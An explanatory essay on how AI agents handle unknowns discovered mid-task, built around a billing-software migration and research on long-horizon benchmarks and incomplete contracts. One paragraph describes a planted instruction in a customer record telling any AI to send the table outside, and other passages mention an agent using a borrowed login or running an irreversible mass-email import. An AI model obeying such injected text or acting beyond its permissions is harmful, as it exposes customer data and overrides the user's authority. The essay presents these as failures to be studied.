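# Unknowns that only surface after an agent has started acting

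## What an agent can learn only by acting

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running a command, editing a file or filling in a web form, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. It acts for a user, the person who gave it the task. Some tasks now run for hours or days, and an agent tends to come across things along the way that nobody mentioned at the start. A fact may differ from what everyone assumed, a colleague may need the same database, a routine step may have a side effect, or the user may have second thoughts. Economists, legal scholars and ethicists have long asked what someone acting for another person should do in such cases, and the people who build and use agents now face the same question in practice.

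### The loop, the specification and the long task

An agent consists of a language model, which makes the decisions, and a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and permissions. Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, documents how the two work together. The model receives the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and any earlier conversation. It then either replies in text or requests a tool call. The harness runs the tool and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. In Anthropic's example, the agent is asked to fix the failing tests in one file. It runs the tests and sees three failures, reads the code, makes an edit and runs the tests again. It could not have chosen that edit at the start because it had not yet seen the failures. Anthropic calls what comes back at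 each step "ground truth" from the environment, a term the developer Simon Willison quotes in *Building effective agents*.

The specification is everything the agent receives before its first action, including the request, standing rules and permissions. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) write it as $S = (G, I, \mathcal{A}, B)$. Here $G$ is a test that the final state must pass, $I$ is a set of conditions that must hold along the way, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the agent may take, and $B$ is a budget of resources such as time or money.

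Suppose a small firm with about 2,000 customers is changing its billing software. On Tuesday the office manager asks an agent to move the customer records into the new system by Friday. $G$ requires a correct record in the new system for every customer. $I$ might include the condition that the old system keeps working until the move is complete. $\mathcal{A}$ covers reading the old database and writing to the new one, and $B$ runs out on Friday. An agent that moves every record but borrows a colleague's login to do it has completed the task, because $G$ holds at the end. It has not achieved what Wang and colleagues call policy-compliant completion, which also requires every action to be within $\mathcal{A}$ and the conditions in $I$ to hold. They also accept safe termination, in which the agent declines to continue or hands the matter to a person in a way the specification permits.

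Wang and colleagues also describe a run as a chain in which the agent acts from a starting state, observes the result and acts again from the new state. It can see only part of each state. On Tuesday morning, the agent knows about the firm's database only what the manager has written, and it learns the rest one observation at a time. How much it has to learn this way varies from task to task, which Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, call the openness of the work. It ranges from tasks where the relevant objects, rules and permissions come with the request to tasks where the agent must find them while acting. In one banking test they describe, the agent has to unlock a customer's card, and it finds the security hold that forbids this only by looking up the bank's policy and inspecting the card.

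Discoveries matter most on long tasks. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) defines a long-horizon workflow as one that takes dozens to hundreds of sequential actions, where a person is available but interrupting them has downsides. The person loses concentration, the work waits for a reply, and too many questions wear down trust.

The number of actions an agent takes is only a rough guide to a task's length. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-step task into eighty steps. They prefer to call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies between steps or recovering from trouble. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, by a different group (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), counts the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need. By that count, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions,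 even if a particular agent takes more.

A long task is also different from a long context, which is a large amount of text that a model can take in at once, and from long-term memory, which keeps information from one step or session to the next. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates the three because a harness can run a long task in a short context by summarising as it goes. Anthropic warns that when its harness summarises older history, specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. The agent may then lack the exact wording it needs to settle a question that comes up later.

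### How a benchmark scores an agent

Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for telling success from failure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sets out the usual terms. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores it. The grader can examine the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, or the outcome, which is the state of the environment afterwards. A transcript can end with the agent saying it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The pass rate is the share of trials that succeed.

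Because an agent behaves differently from one trial to the next, many benchmarks report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a task succeeds. Pu and colleagues use pass@3, so a task counts as solved if any of three tries meets all the criteria. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}3 = 1 - (1-p)^3 .$$

A stricter measure, written pass^k, is the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed, which for three tries is $p^3$. With $p = 0.75$ the first comes to about 98% and the second to about 42%. In practice nobody knows $p$, so researchers run $N$ trials, count the successes $C$, and estimate pass@k as

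$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k},$$

a formula that *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains as an average over every possible group of $k$ runs. Given five trials and two successes, there are ten ways to pick three runs, and only one of them contains no success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 0.9.

Pass@3 is a generous measure for work with unknowns. An agent passes even if it guesses a missing fact correctly in only one of three attempts, whereas the office manager gets a single run on the firm's real customers.

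Typical benchmarks also give the agent an easy setting. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) observe in *Harder Than the Task* that in many benchmarks the agent has its objective and the authority to act from the start, can find whatever information it needs, and works in a fairly stable environment. Often nothing changes except through the agent's own actions. They call the remaining difficulty "technical" and contrast it with "organisational" difficulty, which comes from depending on other people and their work. Their example is finding the start-of-service date for a group of employees after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, and some of these sources may disagree. An agent in a benchmark without organisational difficulty can still run into an awkward fact or a side effect, but it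 will not be blocked by a colleague's job or have a user who reconsiders the request.

### Midway discoveries

A midway discovery is something relevant to how the task should be done that the agent could learn only after starting. *RepoMAS* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction among a task's requirements. The user states some of them, a competent reader can infer others from the request or from ordinary knowledge of the field, and the rest normally emerge during execution, for example from intermediate results or a tool's output. The paper classifies a requirement by how directly the starting material conveys it, regardless of when a particular system notices it. By the same reasoning, an agent that reads carelessly and overlooks a line of the request until its fortieth action has not made a midway discovery, because it could have learned the information before starting.

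An agent has "started" here once it takes its first action, even if that action is only looking at something. An agent that spends its first hour only reading the customer table has started, and may learn a good deal before it changes anything.

Midway discoveries fall into four kinds, and the billing job produces one of each.

The first is a hidden fact, which was already true when the agent started but which the agent did not know. On Wednesday the agent finds sixty pairs of accounts that look like duplicates, with slightly different names or addresses. It can settle most of them from old invoices. For the remaining dozen, it cannot tell from the files whether the two accounts are one customer entered twice or two branches of a business that want separate bills. These are blockers, meaning gaps or contradictions that the agent cannot resolve by exploring and must ask a person about. *HiL-Bench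 (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) builds its tests around blockers, which it divides into missing information, ambiguous requests and contradictory information. In one of its database questions, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without any source that defines how short a quick one is.

A conflict is a clash with someone else's work. That evening the agent tries to take a clean copy of the customer table and cannot, because the accounts team's export job is holding the database. The agent may well be technically able to end the job. But the accounts team has its own reasons for running it, and the office manager may not know them.

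A consequence is an effect of the agent's own action other than the one the user wanted. On Thursday morning, the agent opens the import tool and reads on the settings page that the new system emails every customer whose record it receives. The manager asked the agent to transfer the records and did not mention emailing 2,000 people. The firm cannot recall those emails, so the import is an irreversible action, meaning one whose effects the firm cannot reasonably undo in full.

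The last kind of unknown is a change in the world or in what the user wants. On Thursday afternoon the manager decides to leave out closed accounts, but the agent has already cleaned them and put them in the import file. In one task from the benchmark *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), an agent fills in purchase orders while messages keep arriving. One message raises the hardware budget cap from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different approved vendor, so the agent must work out which entries are now wrong. Xu and colleagues cite a benchmark in which some changes happen without notice, and the agent learns of them only if it looks again. Researchers sometimes call a user's change of mind "intent drift", a term they also use when an agent strays from its goal unprompted.

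The duplicates and the email setting already existed on Tuesday, so a more careful manager could have mentioned them, although at some point listing every contingency takes more effort than it saves. But the manager could not have included Thursday's decision in the specification on Tuesday, however careful they were, because they had not yet made it.

These kinds of unknown sometimes overlap. The export job, for example, is both a fact about the database and a claim on it by the accounts team. Sorting the unknowns is still useful because it shows who can settle each one. Someone in the office knows which customers are which but may have no say over the accounts team's export, and only the manager can agree to the emails.

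### What falls outside the definition

Some gaps are visible in the request itself. "Customer records" may or may not include past invoices, and the agent could ask about that before it touches anything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on when agents should hold back, sorts its cases by whether the problem can be detected before the agent acts. A missing parameter or a pair of conflicting constraints is detectable from the request or the list of tools alone, while a tool failure, conflicting evidence or an emerging risk shows up only when the agent uses the tools. In one task, the agent has to confirm that a policy file is the approved 2024 draft. The file's metadata matches, but the official registry lists 2025, a mismatch the agent could not have found by reading the request. Trinh and colleagues test the same distinction by giving an agent the task description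 and a way to ask questions, but no access to the database, and seeing which blockers it can still identify.

An agent can also fail through lack of skill, even when it has all the information it needs. For example, it might write a faulty script that garbles every name with an accent in it. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, Trinh and colleagues also run each task with all the withheld answers put back. They keep a task only if reference models pass it at most 5% of the time when they cannot ask for the missing answers, and if at least one model comes close to 90% when it has every answer from the start. A model that succeeds with the answers and fails without them has shown that it can do the technical work but mishandled the missing information. The two kinds of failure still overlap, because noticing that something is missing is also a skill.

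Instructions planted by an attacker can look like a change in the user's wishes. Suppose the notes field of one customer record tells any AI system that reads it to send the whole table to an outside address. The agent finds this instruction midway through the task. Although it is new information, it has no authority over the task, because neither the manager nor anyone acting for the manager wrote it. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, treats following malicious instructions hidden in a website as a case of being misled by a third party, and lists it separately from mistakes in carrying out a task the model has understood. The agent should ignore the instruction. The tampering with the firm's records is a hidden fact that the manager would want to hear about.

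### The choices after a discovery

An agent can handle many discoveries on its own. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects agents to fill in unstated details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. Other discoveries leave the agent without a sound basis for continuing. In quality engineering, for example, an analyst has to show that a gauge gives repeatable readings before studying the variation in what it measures. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on prerequisites like this one without revealing in advance which will fail. At each check, the agent can proceed, switch to another analysis, gather more data or stop. When other people's knowledge and consent also matter, the number of options grows to six.

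| Choice | What the agent does | In the billing job |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Keeps to the plan, perhaps with a note of what it found | Waits ten minutes for an export that is nearly done, then takes its copy |
| Investigate | Looks further, usually without changing anything | Compares invoices to see which of two accounts is in use |
| Replan | Changes the remaining steps and keeps the goal | Works from last night's backup while the export runs |
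| Ask | Puts a question to someone who may know the answer | Asks whether two accounts at one address are the same customer |
| Seek fresh approval | Describes the new action or effect and waits for consent | Reports that the import will email every customer, and holds it until the manager agrees |
| Stop | Ends or suspends the work in a safe state and reports | Leaves the old system running and hands over the unfinished import file |

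An agent may message a person to ask for information or to seek approval. It asks about the two accounts because it does not know the answer. For the import, it needs only the manager's consent, because it already knows exactly what the import will do to 2,000 inboxes.

An agent can also combine these choices. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that ask and wait from agents that ask and keep working. An agent that does not ask may proceed on a stated assumption, present the assumption as established, or silently leave out the part that depended on the answer. With a dozen doubtful pairs among 2,000 customers, the billing agent can send its question on Wednesday and prepare everyone else's records while it waits.

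## Why instructions cannot settle everything in advance

A longer request from the office manager could have covered the duplicate accounts and the emails. Economists call the extreme version of such a request a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes what the person doing the work receives for every action in every possible state of the world. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that contracts and the reward functions designers give AI systems, which are numerical scores the systems learn to maximise, are both routinely and unavoidably incomplete, for largely the same reasons. Those reasons also apply to a written request to an agent, although it is looser than a reward function.

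### The cost of writing things down

The simplest reason is that finding, judging and wording a contract term takes effort, and most of the events the terms would cover never happen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties do not intend it to require delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

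The argument has two premises. A clause costs its author time whether or not the event occurs, and it saves time only if the event does occur. Suppose the event has probability $p$, would cost the user $L$ minutes if nobody had provided for it, and takes $c$ minutes to cover in the request. The clause is then worth writing only if

$$pL > c .$$

Say there is a 2% chance that someone has renamed a column in the customer table, and that sorting this out would take two hours. The expected time lost is $0.02 \times 120 = 2.4$ minutes. If a clause covering this case takes five minutes to write, the manager should leave it out.

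The manager should also leave out every other contingency of that size. With 100 of them, the clauses would take 500 minutes to write and would save 240 minutes on average. But if the contingencies are independent, the chance that at least one arises is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87 ,$$

and on average two of them will. The manager has been perfectly sensible, and the agent will still probably run into something that the request does not cover.

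The 87% figure assumes that the problems occur independently of one another, though the average of two holds either way. If one botched upgrade could cause twenty of these problems at once, more weeks would pass without incident and a few would go very badly.

The answer depends on the numbers. If an unwanted mass email would lose the firm a hundred hours through apologies and lost business, a 2% chance of it means an expected loss of two hours, which easily justifies a clause. Reuse can also justify a standing rule, since a clause that takes five minutes to write and saves 2.4 minutes per task is worth having by the third task. An agent that can put a quick question to the manager midway reduces $L$, so even fewer clauses are worth writing. Economists call the corresponding practice planned renegotiation, in which the parties leave a contract open because they expect to know more later.

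Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, challenged this reasoning from within economics. They argued that the difficulty of describing future events, or even of foreseeing them, need not prevent an optimal contract if the parties can forecast the probabilities of their possible payoffs. On this view, the manager only has to say what better and worse results would be worth, without naming the events that lead to them. The theorem rests on technical conditions, and they also give examples in which those conditions fail. Even where the conditions hold, in practice the agent does not know how bad 2,000 unexpected emails would be for the manager. It can find out only if someone puts a value on them, most likely after it has discovered the setting.

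### Preconditions that nobody can finish listing

Even if writing instructions took no effort, a manager could not state every condition on which a job depends. The computer scientist John McCarthy met this difficulty when he tried to express common-sense knowledge in logic that a program could reason with, and in *Circumscription* (1980) he called it the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowboat, for example, the oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and compatible with each other. You can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another.

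A rule that guarantees success would have to list every condition that success depends on. Someone can always name another condition, so no list can guarantee success, and anyone who acts has to assume that the unlisted conditions hold.

Standard logic has no room for an assumption of this kind, because it is monotonic. If a conclusion follows from a set of facts, it still follows when you add more facts. "The boat will get us across" is a conclusion that a person should give up on hearing that the boat leaks. McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a rule for jumping to conclusions in an orderly way. One of his examples concerns a robot's toy blocks:

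$$\forall x\,y\,s.\ \big(\forall z.\ \neg\,\text{prevents}(z, \text{move}(x,y), s)\big) \rightarrow \text{on}(x, y, \text{result}(\text{move}(x,y), s)) .$$

In words, block $x$ ends up on $y$ if nothing prevents the move in situation $s$. Further sentences specify some obstacles, such as another block sitting on top of $x$. Circumscription then adds the conjecture that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts. When a new obstacle turns up, neither the conjecture nor the plan based on it holds any longer.

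McCarthy illustrates the point with an old puzzle about getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a rowboat. An awkward solver proposes walking to a bridge, since nobody ruled one out, and then objects to the official solution because the boat might leak. Convention excludes such things from a puzzle, but McCarthy writes that a sensible person on a real riverbank would treat the absence of bridges and leaks as a hypothesis. The billing agent is in a similar position when it sets out to copy the customer table. It can reasonably assume that the copy will work unless something prevents it, and the accounts team's export job turns out to prevent it.

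McCarthy's account of how people reason suggests that the manager can't replace the list with a small probability of trouble. He says people settle on the normal interpretation of a situation before they consider sea monsters at all, so they usually haven't listed the possibilities to which they would assign probabilities.

### Possibilities that nobody has conceived of

Economists call this last problem unawareness. In the usual Bayesian account of learning, a person starts with all possible states of the world and rules some out as evidence comes in. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) models the opposite process, in which the set of states grows. The model starts with the acts and consequences a person recognises. A state assigns one consequence to each act, so $m$ consequences and $n$ acts give $m^n$ states.

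On Tuesday, the manager might recognise two acts, importing the records all at once or in batches, and two consequences, good records or damaged ones. That makes $2^2 = 4$ states. On Thursday, the agent discovers a third consequence, good records together with an email to every customer. Now there are $3^2 = 9$ states, five of which the manager did not recognise on Tuesday. A person can choose instructions only for states they recognise, so the manager could not have provided for those five, however much effort they made. This differs from considering a clause and deciding that it is not worth five minutes.

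Old beliefs remain useful after such a discovery. In the model, the manager makes room for the new states by reducing the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion. If the manager had put 90% on one group of states and 10% on the rest, and now gives the new states 20%, the old figures fall to 72% and 8%, so their ratio is still nine to one.

Karni and Vierø also consider discoveries of new acts and of new links between known acts and known consequences. A silent-import option in the new billing system would be a new act. Their example of a new link comes from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. To keep ants out of hospital beds, doctors stood the bed legs in bowls of water, where mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but did not conceive that the bowls contributed to the fever. The agent's discovery of the email setting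 is a new link if the manager had thought about mass emails and assumed that an import could not cause one, but a new consequence if the manager had never thought of mass emails in this context.

Failing to think of an event is also different from judging it impossible. Dekel et al. (1998) argue this using short-term contracts, which have an advantage because the near future is easier to anticipate than the distant future. People who gave distant surprises a probability of zero would see no harm in leaving them out of a contract, so they would not see this advantage in a short one. A manager who expects surprises has reason to hand over a long job in stages, which has the same advantage as a short contract.

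The manager can plan for surprises in general without knowing what they will be. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) model such surprises by adding a consequence that means "none of the above". They imagine a patient choosing between two drugs, each of which may succeed, fail or do something nobody has yet described. The patient can fully describe only four of the nine resulting states, but can still fear the other five and choose more cautiously because of them. Similarly, the manager can write "tell me if anything unexpected happens". That clause is useful and easy to write, but it settles only whom the agent should tell. The manager still has to decide on Thursday whether 2,000 customers should get an email.

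### What an instruction is evidence of

Even the manager's written instructions may not cover the case the agent faces. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt and writes a reward function that works well there. When the robot is deployed, it encounters lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her reward function contains no deliberate penalty for it, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive straight in.

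They propose that the robot should treat the reward function as evidence of what Alice wants. Their central premise is that a designer tends to write a reward that produces good behaviour in the setting they have in mind. Formally,

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big]\Big) .$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the set of weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ is the set that would match what she really wants, and $\tilde M$ is the world she had in mind. The average is over the paths $\xi$ that the robot would take in that world if it followed $\tilde w$. The vector $\phi(\xi)$ records how much of each terrain, such as dirt, grass or lava, a path crosses, and $\beta$ reflects how good Alice is at designing rewards.

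If $\tilde M$ contains no lava, every path in it has a lava count of zero. The average is then the same whether Alice's true weight on lava is 0 or −100, so she would be equally likely to write the same reward in either case. Reading that reward therefore cannot change the robot's belief about that weight.

Two managers who both pictured a quiet transfer of records on Tuesday would likewise have written the same billing request, even if one would be horrified by a mass email and the other would not mind. The agent therefore cannot take the request as a sign that its manager accepts the emails.

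Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in simulated grid worlds. The designer's world was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test world was 5% lava. Their robot sampled reward functions that Alice might have meant and chose the path that did best under the worst of them. It entered lava much less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally. This worked even when Alice had built no lava detector and the robot had only raw sensor readings, although the robot did worse when a classifier first assigned every patch of ground to a familiar category. The worlds were small and artificial and the reward functions simple, so the results illustrate the logic of the argument but are weak evidence about office work. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and the researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be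 key.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a method in which designers write a separate reward for each of several environments. The method then combines these rewards, treating each as a separate observation of what the designers want. A self-driving car with one reward written for clear weather and another for rain has more evidence of what its designers want than a car with only the first, but it may still have little evidence of what they would want on ice.

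### General rules, familiarity and better models

A short general rule can replace many specific clauses. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase that has appeared in its path. A human mover with an equivalent contract would walk around the vase, even though the contract did not mention one, because the mover reads the contract together with law and custom, which supply implied terms such as "don't break things". Language models learn from a lot of human writing and have presumably picked up many of the same customs, so general rules partly answer the cost argument.

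A general rule cannot settle everything in advance, because the right rule depends on the particulars. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield vary the example of a mover carrying boxes past a vase. The mover might be unable to meet the deadline without knocking over the vase. The boxes might hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to those same patients. The rule "Don't contact customers unnecessarily" has a similar problem if an automatic email contains the new payment details. To apply the rule, the agent has to know what is in the email and what the firm has already told its customers.

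Knowing the user well is a better answer to the problem of evidence. An agent that saw how the manager reacted to last year's accidental mailing has evidence about the exact case that Tuesday's request left open. But knowing the manager well will not reveal facts the manager does not know, such as whether two accounts at one address belong to the same customer, or decisions the manager has not yet made.

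A more capable model could also change which clauses are worth adding. Suppose the model drafts the hundred clauses and the manager needs only half a minute to approve each one. Each clause saves an expected 2.4 minutes, so the manager should accept them all. The argument that clauses take more time than they save no longer holds for those contingencies, but it still applies to rarer ones. An event with a 0.1% chance of losing two hours has an expected loss of about seven seconds, which does not justify half a minute of the manager's attention. With 2,000 independent events of that kind, the chance of meeting at least one is again about 86%.

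### Taking information away on purpose

LHAW, a benchmark by Pu and colleagues, tests how far capable models can fill gaps in their instructions without help. Its tasks come from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many different tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair. The researchers kept tasks on which current models did reasonably well with full instructions. A language model then identified pieces of information in each request and scored them by how much damage a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one. The researchers deleted one or two pieces at a time, each of which was a goal, a constraint, an input (such as which file to use) or a piece of context (such as the meaning of a term).

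In one task, the agent has to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue (#87CEEB). Without that detail, the agent knows only that it should change the colour.

Pu and colleagues then ran agents several times on each variant and classified each gap as outcome-critical if every trial failed, divergent if at least one trial succeeded but the trials ended in different states, and benign if every trial reached the same successful end. They threw out variants in which the deletion had created a different, valid task. The final set has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

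To measure the value of clarification, the study gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, another language model that knew the original request and answered only questions about the missing pieces. The table gives pass@3, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Full instructions | Information removed | Information removed, agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
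| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The averages combine kinds of gap with very different results. On the outcome-critical variants of MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14% without asking and 70% when it could ask. Its score rose from 73% to 77% on divergent variants and from 90% to 100% on benign ones. All five models passed at least 90% of the benign variants without asking. The objection holds for benign gaps, since the agents usually filled them without help and a clause covering them would have helped very little.

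The type of missing information also mattered. On MCP-Atlas, the models passed 75% to 92% of the variants that lacked context, though there were only about a dozen of these, and 31% to 37% of those that lacked a constraint. This may be because a model can work out what jargon means from its training, whereas a threshold one person picked may not be written down anywhere else.

Which class a gap falls into depends partly on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of SWE-Bench Pro's outcome-critical variants without asking, while GPT-5.2 solved none. All the models in the study date from late 2025, and stronger successors will probably make some outcome-critical gaps benign. But they will not deduce the colour code #87CEEB from an instruction to change the colour unless the code appears somewhere they can look.

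The 70 benign gaps out of 285 don't show how common harmless gaps are in ordinary requests, because Pu and colleagues chose the proportions and their method favoured details that would be damaging to leave out and hard to guess. Of the 233 candidates they generated from TheAgentCompany before choosing the final set, 146 were outcome-critical and 15 were benign.

Pu and colleagues also tried blurring a detail instead of deleting it, for example by writing "a specific shade of blue". On those 233 candidates, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 29.6% of the time after deletions and 19.2% after blurring. The researchers suggest that a missing detail is easier to notice than a vague one, which tends to prompt a confident wrong guess. If so, a manager who describes a detail vaguely may do worse than one who leaves it out.

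Being able to ask did not usually restore full performance, partly because some agents hardly asked. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash never asked and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of trials and its score rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score on the original tasks. Many of the questions were also poor, often because the agent had combined several into one. When Sonnet 4.5 was told that its user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions across 300 trials, down from 186, and gained less from the answers.

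LHAW creates all its gaps by removing information from the request, and a careful reader could notice some of them before starting. Its results therefore measure how much incomplete instructions hurt performance more directly than they measure how agents handle discoveries midway through a task. HiL-Bench separates the two by including a test without database access.

### Writing a specification anyway

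Software engineers dealt with incomplete instructions long before AI agents existed. In *A Rational Design Process* (1986), Parnas and Clements explained why nobody derives a program from its requirements the way a mathematician derives a theorem from axioms. Customers do not know exactly what they want and cannot tell designers everything they do know. Designers learn many of the details only while building, and some of what they learn invalidates the design, so they have to backtrack. Even if every fact were available, there would be too many for people to take in. The world also changes for reasons outside the project. Designers make mistakes, bring in favourite ideas from elsewhere and reuse software written for another purpose. Parnas and Clements concluded that no system had ever been derived purely from its requirements and that probably none ever would be. They drew on experience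 and offered no measurements, but most of their reasons apply directly to a manager briefing an agent.

They still wanted designers to write the requirements down as fully as possible, because looking for the facts before starting leads to better designs and less backtracking. If information is not yet available, the document should mark the gap. It should also list likely changes and specify what the system should do when something goes wrong and it cannot meet its full requirements. They complained that most requirements documents left that last decision to the programmer.

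If the manager had already been unsure about the closed accounts on Tuesday, the request could have included the lines "I may drop the closed accounts. If you can't finish by Friday, leave the old system running." Those lines take less than a minute to write, and after reading them an agent could have left the closed accounts until last.

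## Recognising that a discovery matters

On Thursday morning, the warning that the new system will email every customer is on the import tool's settings page. It helps the manager only if the agent opens that page, sees that the warning bears on its task, and holds the import. The agent can fail at any of these steps. It might run the import from a script and never open the settings, open them to check the file format and skim past the warning, or note in its log that emails will go out and start the import anyway.

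The chance that it handles the discovery well is a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{handled}) = P(\text{appears}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{appears}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{recognised}) .$$

An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time handles only about half of its discoveries. Knowing the overall rate isn't enough to tell which step to fix. More exploration would help the agent that never opens the settings page, but not the one that reads about the emails and carries on.

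Recognition is the hardest of the three to measure. A log records what a tool returned and what the agent did next, but researchers have to infer how the agent interpreted the result, usually from its written reasoning. *DelegationBench* (2026) measures judgement and action at separate stages, finds a gap between them, and deliberately does not combine the results into one score.

### Seeing something and using it

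To separate finding a solution from using it, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted a complete solution in the environments of three benchmarks. In two sets of coding and terminal tasks, it was a script called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and calendars, it was a command listed in the help text. They counted how often the solution appeared in something the agent read, and how often the agent then opened or ran it.

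In over 90% of AppWorld attempts, agents saw help text stating that a command "returns the complete solution to this task", but they used the command in fewer than 7%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they found the script in 79% to 81% of runs and interacted with it in 37% to 50%.

When gpt-oss-120b moved from low to high reasoning effort on Terminal-Bench, the share of discovered solutions it opened rose from 18% to 46%. Giving agents a dedicated file-editing tool lowered this share, even though it raised their success on the coding tasks. Engländer and colleagues conjecture that an agent with a specialised tool falls back on the routine it learned for that tool and examines its surroundings less.

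In some cases, an agent might have left a file called solution.sh unopened because opening it looks a lot like cheating. We can't tell from the counts whether an agent failed to see that the file was useful or chose not to use it, but they do show that an agent can receive information without changing what it does. The study used three models from 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

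### Gaps that only a person can fill

In HiL-Bench, agents are supposed to use what they find, so the innocent explanation doesn't apply. Trinh and colleagues took 150 coding tasks and 150 database questions from existing benchmarks, and trained annotators removed facts the agent would need, made them ambiguous or contradicted them. Each task has three to five of these blockers, 1,131 in total. About 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, one question is about "overcrowded" schools, but the database doesn't define overcrowding. Another is about patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

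A blocker had to meet seven criteria, and the researchers rejected any that failed one.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Realism | The gap could plausibly arise in real engineering or data work |
| Criticality | Work done without the answer would be wrong or unusable |
| Objectivity | There is one exact answer |
| Vast search space | The agent cannot guess the answer or find it by trial and error |
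| Independence | The answer to one blocker does not reveal another |
| No contamination | The answer appears nowhere the agent can look |
| Non-contrivance | The gap grows out of what the task already contains |

HiL-Bench's rule against guessing excludes common engineering defaults, such as three retries or port 8080, so the benchmark leaves out many of the small gaps that an experienced worker would fill without hesitating.

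The agent can ask questions of a simulated colleague, which is a language model like the simulated user in LHAW. The colleague returns the stored answer if a question targets one of the blockers, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

Trinh and colleagues score the questions on precision $P$, the share that target a real blocker, and recall $R$, the share of blockers the agent asks about. They combine the two as

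$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R} .$$

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Recall is 80%, but precision is only $4/50 = 8\%$. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $0.128/0.88 \approx 14.5\%$, whereas a plain average would be 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent cannot get a good score by asking about everything. If it found the same four blockers with five questions, it would score 80%.

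The researchers tested four models with every answer supplied at the start, and again with the answers withheld and the colleague available, measuring success by pass@3.

| Model | Success with all answers | Success when it must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database questions* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
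| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| *Coding tasks* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

(The paper's text puts the best results at 38% on database questions and 12% on coding, slightly different from its own table.)

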